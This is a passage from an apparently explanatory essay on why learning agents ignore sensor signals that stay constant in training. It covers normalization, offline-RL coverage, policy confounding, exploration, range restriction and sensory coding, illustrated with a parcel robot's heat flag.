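The choice of units also matters. For an input that is always c, starting from zero, the weight ends at ct/(c² + 1) and the bias at t/(c² + 1), where t is the target. If a thermometer always reads 20 °C in training and the target is 1, the weight produces almost all of the output, and at 60 °C the output is about 3.0. If the same thermometer reports in kelvin, the readings are 293 and 333, and the output rises only to about 1.14. The coding of a flag matters too. If 1 means "cool" and 0 means "hot", the weight and bias end at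 0.5 each, and the first "hot" reading cuts the output in half.

False alarms help by determining the weight on the flag. If the flag is sometimes 1 and sometimes 0 while the target is always 1, the only exact solution is w = 0 and b = 1, and gradient descent converges to it from any starting point if the learning rate is small enough. The model then has learned to ignore the flag, whereas with a constant input it has learned nothing about what a change would mean.

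### What carries over to neural networks

Each unit in the first layer of a neural network also multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a bias. By the chain rule, the derivative for a weight is the derivative for the unit's bias multiplied by the input. Two of the results above therefore hold exactly under plain gradient descent, however deep the network is. A weight on an input that is always 0 never changes, and a weight on an input that is always c changes c times as much as the bias.

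Programmers normally start a network with small random weights, because units that started with identical weights would stay identical. The weights on a flag that is always 0 still have their random initial values at the end of training, although the later layers have changed. The first "hot" reading therefore pushes the output in an arbitrary direction, and two robots that behaved identically in training can respond to it differently.

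Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each update, reduces this effect. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.01, a weight that receives no gradient loses three millionths of its value per update, and about 5% of it is left after a million updates. When an input is always 1 and the decay applies only to weights, as is common, the whole output gradually moves onto the bias, and a later reading of 3 has no effect. If the decay applies equally to weights and biases, the output stays split about evenly between the weight and the bias.

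Sharing parameters between states can also leave a network worse prepared than a table. Suppose the policy's preference for the fast gear is b + w × flag, passed through a softmax, and the flag is always 0 in training. The bias b might grow to 6, which gives the fast gear a probability of 99.75%. If w is still 0 when the flag first reads 1, that probability is unchanged, whereas the table gave 50%. The robot is also slow to learn from the mistake, because the gradient contains the probability of the better action. That probability is now tiny, so the gradient towards the slow gear is about a hundred times smaller than it would be at 50%. Agarwal and colleagues describe vanishing gradients at poor, nearly certain policies as a significant practical issue. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* cites a proof that softmax policy gradients can take exponentially long,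 or longer, to escape such policies.

It is harder to say what the later layers do. A network may learn an internal representation that drops any input it doesn't need for prediction. In the linear model with false alarms, we can prove algebraically that this happens. There is no such simple argument for a deep network, because many different sets of weights give the same outputs on the training data, so one has to test the particular network. Networks also tend to forget states they no longer visit, but this too is an observation and not a theorem. A table doesn't forget in this way, because training on cool states never changes its "hot" entries.

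### Inputs rescaled by their own history

Sensors report in different units, so many training programs normalize each input. They subtract its running mean and divide by its running standard deviation, which puts ordinary readings roughly between −3 and 3. A constant input becomes 0, so its weights receive no gradient and the bias alone learns any constant offset. But the input's standard deviation is almost zero, so dividing by it greatly magnifies the first real change.

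Two widely used libraries, Gymnasium and Stable-Baselines3, both compute

normalized reading = (reading − mean) / √(variance + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Both set it to 10⁻⁸ by default. Stable-Baselines3 also clips the result to the range from −10 to 10, while Gymnasium's normalizer has no clipping. Stable-Baselines3's *Changelog* (2026) lists no change to these defaults up to version 2.9.0, released in June 2026.

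Suppose an exact heat flag has sent 0 for a million steps. Gymnasium starts its running variance at 1 but gives that starting value a weight of only 0.0001 of an observation, so the variance is now 0.0001/1,000,000 = 10⁻¹⁰. If the designer then freezes the statistics, as is usual once training is over, the first "hot" reading becomes

(1 − 0) / √(10⁻¹⁰ + 10⁻⁸) ≈ 9,950.

If the weight still has a random value of 0.05, a reading of almost 10,000 adds almost 500 to the unit's input, enough to outweigh everything else the robot observes. Stable-Baselines3 would clip the reading to 10, so the same weight would add 0.5.

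If the statistics are not frozen, both libraries include the new reading before they normalize it. The variance jumps to about 10⁻⁶, and the first "hot" reading becomes about 995. The normalized value then falls as more "hot" readings arrive, reaching about 10 after 10,000 of them. The robot therefore receives a different number for the same message each time, while it should be learning what the message means. Gymnasium's documentation warns that normalization may be wrong if the policy has changed recently, and a change of building should have a similar effect.

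Clipping prevents the enormous numbers but can erase the information a designer wanted. If a motor's temperature sensor averages 20 °C throughout training, with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, a reading of 21 °C becomes 10, which is already the limit. A reading of 90 °C also becomes 10, so the policy can't distinguish a slightly warm motor from one that is about to fail. The sensor is still accurate, but the information is lost in a step of the program that few people inspect. Libraries differ on clipping, and ProtoMotions, for instance, makes it optional.

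### Learning from recorded data

A designer may not want a robot to experiment at all, and may train it on old records instead. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines this kind of learning by its fixed dataset. An earlier policy, called the behaviour policy, collected the data once, and the new policy has no contact with the environment until training is over. If the records come from the cool room, they contain no hot motors, and the robot can't encounter one by accident during training.

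Researchers describe the gap as missing coverage and measure it with a concentrability coefficient. Chen and colleagues define it as

C* = max over (s, a) of d*(s, a) / d_b(s, a),

where d* is the share of time that an optimal policy spends in each combination of state and action, and d_b is the share of the records with that combination. They count 0/0 as 0.

Suppose the robot will work in a building where the motor is hot in 5% of steps, so an optimal policy spends 5% of its time in the slow gear with a hot motor. If the motor was hot in 0.1% of the records and the old policy used the slow gear in a tenth of those records, C* is 0.05/0.0001 = 500. The amount of data the robot needs grows in proportion to C*. With records from the cool room alone, C* is infinite. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a 2021 proof by Rashidinejad and colleagues that in this case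 no algorithm is guaranteed to do better than the old policy.

But if the robot will work in the cool room, hot states count as 0/0 and drop out of the formula. Records of a robot that always used the fast gear then have C* = 1, the best possible value, although they contain nothing about what a "hot" reading means. The coefficient measures coverage for one environment, so a designer who calculates it for the training environment will not find that this information is missing.

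More passes over the same records don't help. A table entry with no records is never updated, no matter how many passes the algorithm makes. If an entry has a few records, more passes make the algorithm fit them more closely but don't make them more reliable. Chen and colleagues give an example with two actions whose rewards average 1 and 0, plus random noise. The records contain the worse action only once. An algorithm that picks the action with the higher recorded average loses at least 0.075 on average, however many records there are of the better action, because noise sometimes makes the worse action's single recorded reward the higher of the two averages.

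Repetition can even do harm. The Q-learning update takes a maximum over all actions in the next state, including actions the records don't contain for that state. If a network's estimate for one of these is too high, the error spreads to other states and grows with each round. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) compared one round of policy improvement with many rounds on the same data. On records from a moderately good controller for a simulated hopping robot, one round scored 83.3 and many rounds scored 54.2. On records of random behaviour from a simulated running robot, many rounds did better, scoring 16.3 against 6.9. They recommend repetition when the dataset is large and covers many states and actions. None of this affects a state entirely missing from the records, since the update never uses its entries.

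The standard remedy for sparse data is pessimism, which subtracts a penalty from an action's estimated value, with a larger penalty when there are fewer records. This keeps an agent away from actions with little data, but it doesn't help the agent choose an action in a state with no records. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* describes a pessimistic algorithm whose penalty in such a state exceeds any possible value. The algorithm never lets an estimate fall below 0, so every action in that state gets a value of 0, and the robot is left with the same tie as in the untouched Q-table.

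Theorists have since reduced the coverage they need to assume. Early results required data on everything that any policy might do. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes the shift to covering a single good policy, and reports that researchers have now settled how much data is needed by the best methods that start by estimating a model of the environment. Theorists still have to assume some coverage, though. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (October 2026), for example, assumes enough data on the states and actions relevant to the target policy. C* is also hard to check, because it depends on the optimal policy, which the designer doesn't know, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

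A result about agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited time is especially relevant to warning signals. Such an agent may pass through some states only at the beginning. For example, a robot might start its shift with a hot motor, cool down in the slow gear and stay cool from then on, so its long-run share of time with a hot motor is zero. Zurek, Zamir and Chen (2025) proved in *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* that data from the long-run states alone can be insufficient, however much of it there is. But the data needed from each temporary state is limited to roughly the square of the time the good policy takes to reach its normal routine from the worst starting point. If the robot needs 30 steps to cool down, that means on the order of 900 records for each temporary state, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.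 This number doesn't grow however close to optimal the designer wants the robot to be.

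## How the agent's own choices keep a signal useless

Unlike a robot that learns from old records, a robot that learns from its own experience chooses its data as well as its actions. This can create a loop in which its policy determines which states it visits, those states determine which signals are worth using, and its use of those signals determines which policy earns the most. As a result, a signal can stay useless throughout training even though the best possible policy would use it.

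### A shortcut that pays only with the flag

Suppose the parcel robot can take two routes to the loading bay. A long, flat route always gives a reward of 0.6 per trip. On a steep shortcut, the motor is hot by the halfway point with probability 0.3. At that point the robot gets one reading of the heat flag, which is right 90% of the time, and either presses on or turns back. Pressing on gives a reward of 1 if the motor is cool and −4 if it is hot. Turning back gives 0.4.

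A robot that ignores the flag should avoid the shortcut. If it always presses on, it averages 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5 per trip, and if it always turns back, it gets 0.4. But suppose it turns back only when the flag reads "hot":

- In 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of trips the motor is cool and the flag reads "cool", which contributes 0.63.
- In 0.3 × 0.1 = 3% of trips the motor is hot but the flag reads "cool", which costs 0.03 × 4 = 0.12.
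- In the other 34% of trips the flag reads "hot", and turning back contributes 0.34 × 0.4 = 0.136.

The total is 0.646, which beats the flat route, but only by a small margin. The flag is therefore material. If the flag were right only 87% of the time, the flat route would be better.

To gain the extra 0.046, the robot has to change both its route and its response to the flag. A robot that takes the flat route, and would press on whatever the flag showed, earns 0.6. If it changes only its response to the flag, it still earns 0.6, because it never reaches the halfway point of the shortcut. If it changes only its route, it earns −0.5.

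Most learning algorithms change a policy gradually, so it helps to look at mixtures. Let p be the probability that the robot takes the shortcut, and t the probability that it turns back after a "hot" reading. If it always presses on after a "cool" reading, its average reward is

J = 0.6 + p · (1.146t − 1.1),

and the slopes that a gradient method would follow are

∂J/∂p = 1.146t − 1.1,

∂J/∂t = 1.146p.

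The second slope is proportional to p, so the less often the robot takes the shortcut, the more slowly it learns to respond to the flag. The first slope is negative until t exceeds about 0.96, so training makes the robot less likely to take the shortcut until it turns back at nearly every "hot" reading.

If training follows these slopes exactly, in very small steps, then p² − (t − 0.96)² stays constant until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1, so the starting point decides the outcome. A robot that begins by turning back at half of the "hot" readings will master the shortcut if it also begins by taking it on more than 46% of trips. If it begins at 40%, it stops taking the shortcut by the time it has learned to turn back at about 73% of "hot" readings, and both slopes then keep it there. A softmax policy never gives the shortcut a probability of exactly zero, so it could recover in principle,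 but it would take the shortcut so rarely that learning would almost stop.

### Policy confounding

An agent's policy can also make an observation redundant in states that the agent does visit. Suppose the robot always rests at a charging dock before it climbs a ramp. The motor is then always cool on the ramp, so the robot can ignore the flag there. If a closed door forces it to climb without resting, its habit of ignoring the flag may damage the motor.

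Suau and colleagues define this effect, policy confounding, in terms of state representations. A representation Φ keeps some of the observation variables and drops the rest. It is Markov if the variables it keeps are enough to predict the reward and the next representation, in every state and for every action. It is π-Markov if this holds in the states that the policy π visits, for the actions that π takes there. The policy confounds the representation if, for some state s and action a,

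R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if there is a similar difference in the probabilities of the next representation. The left side is the reward in those states that match Φ(s) and that the policy visits. The "do" on the right side means that all matching states count, visited or not. On the ramp, with only the location in Φ, the left side covers cool motors and the right side covers hot ones too. Suau and colleagues prove that whenever a policy lets an agent manage with fewer variables than a minimal Markov representation contains, the policy confounds the smaller representation.

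They tested this in three small grid worlds. In the Frozen T-Maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must walk to the goal of the same colour at the far end. The reward is 1 for reaching the right goal, -1 for the wrong one, and -0.1 for every step. The agent always sees its location and can remember earlier observations. Once it has settled on one path for green and a separate path for purple, it can tell from its location which signal it received, so it can forget the signal. The test version has ice in the middle that makes the agent slip from one path to the other.

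In Key2Door, the agent must fetch a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. The test starts it near the door without the key. The third environment, Diversion, is the grid where the agent can ignore the digit for its row because it never enters the bottom row. The test adds an obstacle that forces it into that row.

The researchers trained agents ten times with each of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a policy-gradient method that learns only from the current policy's experience. A deep Q-network (DQN) applies Q-learning to stored experiences, many from earlier policies. In all three environments, PPO's test results improved at first and then got worse once the agent committed to one route, while its training results stayed good. DQN performed optimally in both versions, but when it stored only the last 10,000 experiences instead of 100,000, its test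 results also declined.

A PPO agent learned to use the signal near the goals, then lost that ability as its route became fixed. The researchers swapped green for purple in the agent's remembered observations and measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the swap had a large effect near the goals. By 100,000 steps, it had an effect only at the start.

In Diversion, the row digit becomes constant. In the other two environments, the missing information still varies, but the agent's location is enough to infer it. The researchers designed all three environments to expose the problem, and they leave open how common it is in realistic tasks.

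In a follow-up, Suau found that how the training algorithm weights its updates makes a large difference. In this version of Key2Door, the agent can see whether it has the key. An agent that moves at random already has the key on 83.2% of its visits to the location next to the door, and one that chooses the best action 90% of the time has it on 99.9%. Moving right there returns 1 with the key and 0 without it. If the algorithm weights each update by this raw return, it reinforces moving right with the key and does nothing to discourage moving right without it. The algorithm can instead use the advantage, which is the return minus an average return. If it estimates that average from the location alone, the weights for the 90% agent are 0.006 with the key and −0.994 without it, so moving right without the key has a strong effect even though it is rare.

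PPO agents did well in all three tests when trained on advantages and badly when trained on raw returns. Most PPO programs also rescale the advantages in each batch of data to a standard size, and in Key2Door this undid the benefit. Suau suggests that this rescaling explains PPO's poor results in the earlier experiments. Like the natural policy gradient, training on advantages can help only with states that the agent sometimes visits.

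### Beliefs that nothing tests

Economists have studied a similar circle among people. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) describes a situation in which each player responds in the best way to their beliefs about the others. Those beliefs are correct about everything that happens while all players keep to their strategies, but may be wrong about anything else. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine explain that a player may be mistaken about how opponents would respond to a deviation, and nobody discovers the mistake because nobody deviates.

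For the parcel robot, the building takes the place of the opponents. The robot expects 0.6 from the flat route and gets it on every trip. It may expect no more than 0.4 from the shortcut. That estimate is too low for a robot with a heat flag, but the robot never learns this because it never takes the shortcut.

Formenti (2026) proves in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* that, when players suspect their own models are wrong, more informative feedback shrinks the set of actions that can persist in equilibrium. But this depends on the feedback players get from the actions they actually take. A robot on the flat route learns nothing new about the shortcut from the heat flag, so it keeps its low estimate of the shortcut.

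Trying every action is not always enough either. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) introduced the equilibrium concept of that name. In such an equilibrium, each player acts on the belief that best fits the data, out of those the player considers possible, and the data depend on the players' own actions. If none of those beliefs is true, the player can stay wrong despite constant experimentation.

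One of their examples is an instructor who praises or criticizes a student after one performance and then watches the next. The two performances are independent, but the instructor assumes that the second equals the first plus an effect of the praise or criticism. Suppose the instructor criticizes every below-average performance. These average about 0.8 standard deviations below the mean, and the next performances average the mean, so criticism seems to add 0.8. By the same reasoning, praise for above-average performances seems to subtract 0.8. The instructor uses both all the time, and more data only strengthen the mistaken belief. A robot whose agent state leaves out something important, such as the weight of its load, could make a similar mistake, and more exploration would not correct it.

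An agent with a correct model might seem safe from all this, but it can suffer from the same problem. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, consider a firm that chooses an amount of advertising x and observes sales

y = α + βx + ε,

where ε is random noise. The firm knows that sales follow this formula, but has to learn the baseline α and the effect of advertising β. It updates its estimates a and b by Bayes' rule. Its profit is y − x²/2, so the choice with the highest expected profit is x = b.

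Suppose α and β are both 10, but the firm estimates a = 26 and b = 8. It chooses x = 8 and expects sales of 26 + 8 × 8 = 90. True average sales are 10 + 10 × 8 = 90, so the firm sees nothing wrong. It earns 90 − 32 = 58 on average and could earn 110 − 50 = 60 by choosing x = 10, but it estimates that this choice would earn only 26 + 80 − 50 = 56.

Noise in the sales figures shifts the estimates a little, and the firm's choices shift with them. The firm can then compare sales at different values of x, which gives it some evidence about β. But a small change in x produces little evidence, so the next revision of b tends to be smaller, and the next change in x smaller still. The total evidence remains finite. Kaji and colleagues prove that under fairly mild conditions, the probability of ever learning the true β is zero. The main ones are that the choice varies smoothly with the beliefs and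 responds to changes in b that leave predicted sales the same.

They also simulated 2,000 such firms, all with the same initial beliefs, centred on the true values. After 5,000 periods, the estimates had almost stopped changing. The baseline estimate was too high for 56% of the firms and too low for the other 44%.

These firms maximize each period's profit and place no value on information. A firm that plans ahead would experiment when it expects the knowledge to raise later profits, but Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, reach the same conclusion for every discount factor below 1. As the firm becomes more certain of its beliefs, the value of another experiment becomes too small to justify running enough of them to learn the whole truth. Only an infinitely patient firm has a good reason to do so. The result assumes that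 all the evidence comes from the firm's own choices, so outside data, compulsory experiments or natural variation could change it.

The parcel robot chooses between two routes rather than among a continuous range of actions, so a small change in its estimates doesn't change its route, and the evidence about the shortcut stops completely. The argument about patience also applies to a robot that learns while it works. With a discount factor of 0.95 per trip, an extra 0.046 on every later trip is worth 0.046 × 19 = 0.87 today. If the robot presses on regardless of the flag, one trip on the shortcut earns 1.1 less than the flat route, so the experiment would not be worth it even if the robot learned everything from that one trip.

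This doesn't apply in the same way to a robot that trains in a simulator, where the designer loses only computing time when the robot misses out on reward. The designer can then make the robot explore far more than would benefit the robot itself.

### A signal can matter only while the agent is learning

The parcel robot needs the flag to discover that the shortcut is worthwhile, and it still needs the flag on every later trip. In other tasks, an agent needs an observation to find a good policy but hardly needs it afterwards.

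*Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery* (Terpin and D'Andrea, 2025) demonstrated this with a cylinder in a tabletop water channel. The agent controlled how fast the cylinder rotated, and its task was either to raise or to lower the drag, the force of the water on the cylinder. It trained on the real apparatus for 60 one-minute episodes. It always observed the drag, its previous command and the motor's speed. In half the runs it also observed the flow of the water behind the cylinder, which a camera and laser measured from the movement of tiny particles.

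The researchers trained ten agents in each condition. The table gives the average change in drag over the last ten episodes, relative to an uncontrolled cylinder, with the standard deviation across runs. The last column shows how long the agents took to first reach 80% of the effect of a good rhythmic rotation the researchers had found by systematic search.

| Task | Flow observations | Change in drag | Average time to reach 80% |
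|---|---|---|---|
| Raise drag | yes | +25.5% ± 0.9% | 10.1 minutes |
| Raise drag | no | +1.8% ± 4.3% | no run reached it |
| Lower drag | yes | −32.4% ± 1.6% | 4.4 minutes |
| Lower drag | no | −31.4% ± 2.1% | 9.0 minutes |

The agent succeeded at raising drag only when it had the flow observations. When the task was to lower drag, the observations mainly made learning faster. The two tasks used the same apparatus, and their rewards differed only in sign.

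Terpin and D'Andrea then recorded the commands of agents that had the flow observations and replayed each recording five times without any observations. Over the last ten recordings from each of three training runs, the replays raised drag by 23.2% when the goal was to raise it and lowered it by 32.1% when the goal was to lower it. These fixed sequences of commands did nearly as well as the agents that had produced them, although no agent without flow observations had discovered how to raise drag.

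They suggest this is because drag usually falls when the cylinder starts to rotate, even if it rises later. In 96.1% of the 1,092 recorded episodes with a sustained increase, drag fell first. This early fall rewards an agent trying to lower drag but discourages one trying to raise it. The flow observations may help the second agent recognise that the early loss leads to a later gain. The experiment does not prove this, or show which part of the learning process benefits.

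The main experiment used DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment, but three other algorithms also failed to raise drag without flow observations, and one of them still failed after ten hours. However, the researchers started the replays after the water had settled and did not disturb the flow during them. An agent that can see the flow might cope with a disturbance much better than a fixed list of commands would.

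A claim that a signal is useless should therefore specify when, because a signal that is useless for carrying out a finished policy may be essential for finding it, or for coping with unusual conditions later. The parcel robot might use its flag to learn a pattern of fast and slow steps that keeps the motor cool on a ramp, then follow the pattern without checking the flag. A designer who removed the flag from the trained robot would see no change, but a new robot without the flag might never find the pattern.

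This doesn't help when a signal is constant throughout training. The water's flow varied from the first episode, so the agent could learn from it immediately. The heat flag can help the robot discover the shortcut only if the robot sometimes takes it while still learning.

### What exploration can do, and what it costs

The usual way to get an agent into new states is exploration, in which it sometimes takes an action other than the one it currently rates highest. In the simplest method, it picks an action at random in a fixed share of steps.

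If exploration brings the parcel robot to the halfway point of the shortcut often enough, the robot learns how to respond to the flag. After a "hot" reading, continuing gives an average reward of about −3 and turning back gives a reward of 0.4, so the robot doesn't need many visits to learn which is better. Once it responds well to the flag, the shortcut is also the better route.

Exploration helped in two of the three grid worlds of Suau and colleagues. A DQN agent with the small store of experiences coped with the ice if it kept exploring in 10% of steps. PPO also coped when the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones. The same approach worked in Diversion but failed in Key2Door. A likely reason is that random moves seldom bring an agent to the door without the key.

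The timing of exploration also matters. In the original experiments, the DQN agent explored heavily at first and stopped after 20,000 steps. With the small store, the agent then lost what it had learned from its early experiences as newer ones replaced them.

Exploration cannot help with an unreachable state, and it can be too slow to be useful when reaching a state takes many actions in a row that the agent rarely takes. Suppose the robot has to climb for five steps before the flag matters, and at each step it prefers to go back. If it explores in 10% of steps by choosing at random between climbing and going back, it climbs with probability 0.05 at each step, so it will make all five steps about once in 3.2 million attempts.

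Random actions also change which policy is best for as long as the agent keeps taking them. Suppose the robot always takes the shortcut, but in a fraction e of trips it chooses at random at the halfway point whether to continue or turn back. Its average reward falls from 0.646 to 0.646 − 0.696e. If e is above about 6.6%, the shortcut gives a lower average reward than the flat route. A policy-gradient method that takes into account the reward lost to its own random actions would then learn to take the flat route, even with perfect estimates. Q-learning avoids this particular problem because its update assumes that the agent will choose the best action next.

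The problem is hardest when the unvisited states are dangerous. A robot that doesn't yet know what the flag means might press on half the time, whatever the reading. Over a hundred trips on the shortcut, it would press on with a hot motor and overheat it about 15 times, and it would earn about 65 less than on the flat route. At a gain of 0.046 per trip, the robot would need about 1,400 later trips to make up the difference, even if a ruined motor counts as a loss of only 4.

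Suau and colleagues point out that agents in safety-critical applications have to stay within certain boundaries. The designer of a real robot would therefore tend to forbid exploration near the motor's limit, where the robot would have learned what the flag is for.

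## How a sensor's range and resolution create the problem

A robot's motor warms up and cools down many times a day, even if it never gets near its limit. The robot's observations may not show this, because even a sensor that works perfectly can give the same reading at every temperature the motor reaches in training.

A sensor can give the agent no useful information when the temperature never crosses the sensor's threshold. A heat flag that switches to "hot" at 80 °C reads "cool" all day if the motor stays between 25 °C and 60 °C.

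A sensor can also saturate, or reach the end of its scale. If a thermometer's scale stops at 60 °C and heavy loads keep the motor between 65 °C and 90 °C, the thermometer always reads 60. A program that clips its inputs can have the same effect on a thermometer with a longer scale. Saturation is worse than a high threshold because the flag will still change when the motor gets too hot, while the saturated thermometer reads 60 until the motor fails.

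Finally, the sensor's steps may be too coarse. Suppose a thermometer covers a range of 256 degrees and rounds to the nearest degree. If the motor spent equal time at all these temperatures, each reading would carry log₂ 256 = 8 bits of information about the temperature. Halving the motor's temperature range removes about one bit, so if the motor varies over only 16 degrees, each reading carries 4 bits. If the motor stays within half a degree of 25 °C, every reading is 25 and carries no information.

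Noise can help here. Suppose the motor is at a steady 25.3 °C, and random noise with a standard deviation of half a degree affects the measurement before the thermometer rounds it. The readings are mostly 25, often 26 and occasionally 24, and they average 25.3. A robot that averages a hundred independent readings can estimate the temperature to within about 0.06 degrees, whereas a noiseless thermometer would always read 25.

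Without noise, rounding hides a rise from 25.0 °C to 25.4 °C. The rise doesn't affect the choice of gear, but if it happens every day at the same point on the route, it might be an early sign of a worn bearing.

Distance can limit a sensor too. In *The Introspective Agent*, Pratt, Weihs and Farhadi (2022) trained simulated predators to chase prey around a circular arena. While the prey was out of view, the three numbers that described its position and heading were all −1, wherever it went. Training the predators to plan further ahead, by giving more weight to later rewards, doubled the number of prey they caught when they could see across the whole arena but made little difference when their vision was short-range.

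### Restriction of range

A thermometer with very fine steps avoids the constant reading, but if the temperature varies little, the readings will still seem less useful than they are. Psychologists call this restriction of range. It arises when they check whether an entrance test predicts later performance, because they have performance records only for the people who were admitted, whose scores are close together. Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, illustrate it with 5,000 simulated people whose test scores correlate 0.60 with their performance. Among the higher-scoring half, the correlation is only 0.398.

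For the robot, let r be the correlation between the motor's temperature and its rate of wear over the full range of temperatures. Let u be the standard deviation of the temperature in training, divided by its standard deviation over the full range. If we scale both variables to have a standard deviation of 1 over the full range, the best straight line through the data has slope r, and the scatter around it has variance 1 − r². In training, the temperature accounts for a variance of only r²u² in the wear, while the scatter is as large as before. The correlation is the square root of the temperature's share of the total variance:

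r(restricted) = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

Hunter, Schmidt and Le (2006), in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings*, give the same formula, arranged slightly differently. With r = 0.8 and u = 0.1, the correlation in training is 0.08/√0.3664, or about 0.13. Temperature explains 64% of the variation in wear over the full range, but less than 2% in training. The usual statistical test needs 7 independent observations to distinguish a correlation of 0.8 from zero, and about 220 for a correlation of 0.13.

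Each extra degree adds the same wear everywhere on the line, so with enough data an agent could learn the line from a narrow range in training and extend it.

The formula assumes that the relationship is a straight line and that the scatter is the same at all temperatures. It doesn't require a normal distribution, as Carretta and Ree (2021) point out in *Correction for Range Restriction*. A motor that suffers no damage below 80 °C and a great deal above it breaks the first assumption. In a cool training room, the correlation between temperature and damage is then zero instead of 0.13, and so is the slope. Psychologists also use the formula in reverse to estimate the full-range correlation from a restricted one, but a restricted correlation of zero gives zero again. The formula therefore suits signals whose importance grows steadily, but it can badly understate the problem for warning signals.

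Restriction can also make the better of two signals look like the worse one. In another of Dunbar and Linn's examples, two tests have correlations of 0.50 and 0.45 with performance. If an employer hires only the top 5% on the first test, the correlations among those hired fall to 0.21 and 0.30. Similarly, if a robot uses its thermometer to keep its motor near 25 °C, the thermometer's readings vary little because the robot relies on them. A designer who ranks sensors by their correlations in the training records may then discard the most important one.

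Selecting which cases are observed can even reverse the sign of a correlation. Carretta and Ree describe a study from the Second World War in which 1,036 soldiers entered pilot training regardless of their aptitude scores. One test correlated positively with success among all the trainees, but negatively among those who would have met the standards in force at the end of the war. This is probably because anyone who met the standards despite a low score on that test must have done well on others. Similarly, if a robot takes heavy parcels only when its motor is cool, its records may show more wear at low temperatures.

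### Efficient coding in the fly's eye

If a sensor has only a few distinguishable levels, a designer has to decide how to space them. *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity* (Laughlin, 1981) suggests one answer, based on cells in the blowfly's eye that respond to contrast, meaning how much brighter or darker a spot is than the average around it. As Atick (1992) explains in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, many inputs push such a cell to its limit if it is too sensitive, and many of its levels go unused if it isn't sensitive enough.

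When noise is negligible, the cell conveys the most information if it uses every level equally often. A cell with four levels should use one for the darkest quarter of the contrasts it receives, another for the next quarter, and so on. The levels are then closer together where contrasts are more common. With many levels, the response to a contrast is proportional to the share of contrasts that lie below it.

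Laughlin measured how often each contrast occurs in horizontal scans of dry woodland and lakeside vegetation. He also recorded how the cells responded when a steady light suddenly became brighter or dimmer. The responses closely followed the predicted curve. Atick notes that on this curve, the cell's sensitivity drops to zero as contrasts become improbable. The response curve that conveys the most information in ordinary conditions is therefore almost useless for distinguishing one extreme contrast from another.

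Some sensory cells adjust their range as conditions change. *Context dependent adaptation in a neural computation* (2025) describes a motion-sensitive neuron in the fly whose range expands or contracts with the spread of velocities it is encountering. This prevents saturation, but the same response can then correspond to different velocities at different times. A reading that a program normalizes by its recent history is ambiguous in much the same way.

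The response curve that conveys the most information may not be the one that helps an animal most. Park and Pillow (2026), in *Bayesian efficient coding*, reanalysed Laughlin's measurements and found that the information-maximizing curve fitted them with a typical error of 0.051. They got a better fit, with a typical error of 0.015, from a curve that minimizes the average square root of the error in estimating the contrast. This curve gives rare contrasts more levels than the information-maximizing curve does.

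Schaffner, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes*, derived the same curve by assuming that a fly chooses between objects whose value rises with their contrast. Mistakes about rare, extreme contrasts can then do a lot of harm, so the fly benefits from giving those contrasts more levels. They call the fly evidence anecdotal, because nobody knows how contrast relates to a fly's survival. They therefore tested the idea on people, who had to pick the more diagonal of two striped patches. Nearly horizontal and vertical stripes were the most common. When every correct answer earned the same amount, accuracy didn't change noticeably during training. When the payment depended on how diagonal the chosen patch was, accuracy improved more for the rarer diagonal stripes.

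Schaffner and colleagues use a formula that covers a whole family of such arrangements:

J(s) ∝ k · f(s)^q.

J(s) is the precision of the sensor for input s, k is the total resources available, and f(s) is how often the input occurs. A smaller q gives rare inputs a larger share of the precision. For example, if one input is a hundred times rarer than another, it gets a hundredth of the precision when q is 1, but a tenth when q is 0.5. If an input never occurs, f(s) is zero, so the precision is zero for any positive q. So if a designer uses this formula with training frequencies to set a sensor's levels, states outside the training range get no precision.

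### Usual conditions or emergencies

The designer of a thermometer faces the same choice. Suppose the motor's temperature is spread evenly between 24.5 °C and 25.5 °C in ordinary work, but might reach 90 °C in an emergency. The table compares four ways to measure it with 256-level thermometers.

| Design | Different readings in ordinary work | Information per reading | Reading at 90 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
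| 1-degree steps over 256 degrees | 1 | 0 bits | right to within half a degree |
| All 256 levels between 24.5 °C and 25.5 °C | 256 | 8 bits | same as at 26 °C |
| 0.1-degree steps from 20 °C to 40 °C, then 2-degree steps up to 152 °C | 10 | 3.3 bits | right to within 1 degree |
| Two thermometers, one with 1-degree steps and one with the fine scale | 256 | 8 bits | right to within half a degree |

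The fine scale works well for small adjustments but not in an emergency. Uneven steps are a good compromise, since a robot with a motor at 90 °C should slow down, and an error of one degree will seldom change that. The number of levels to keep for high temperatures depends on how much harm a mistake there would do and how often the motor will reach them in the robot's working life, which is hard to judge from how often it reaches them in training.

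A pair of thermometers does best in the table, but the wide-range one reads 25 throughout training, so the robot never practises with any other reading from it. Uneven steps only partly avoid this, because the robot practises with just 10 of the 256 levels, all near 25 °C.

### Two sensors for breathing

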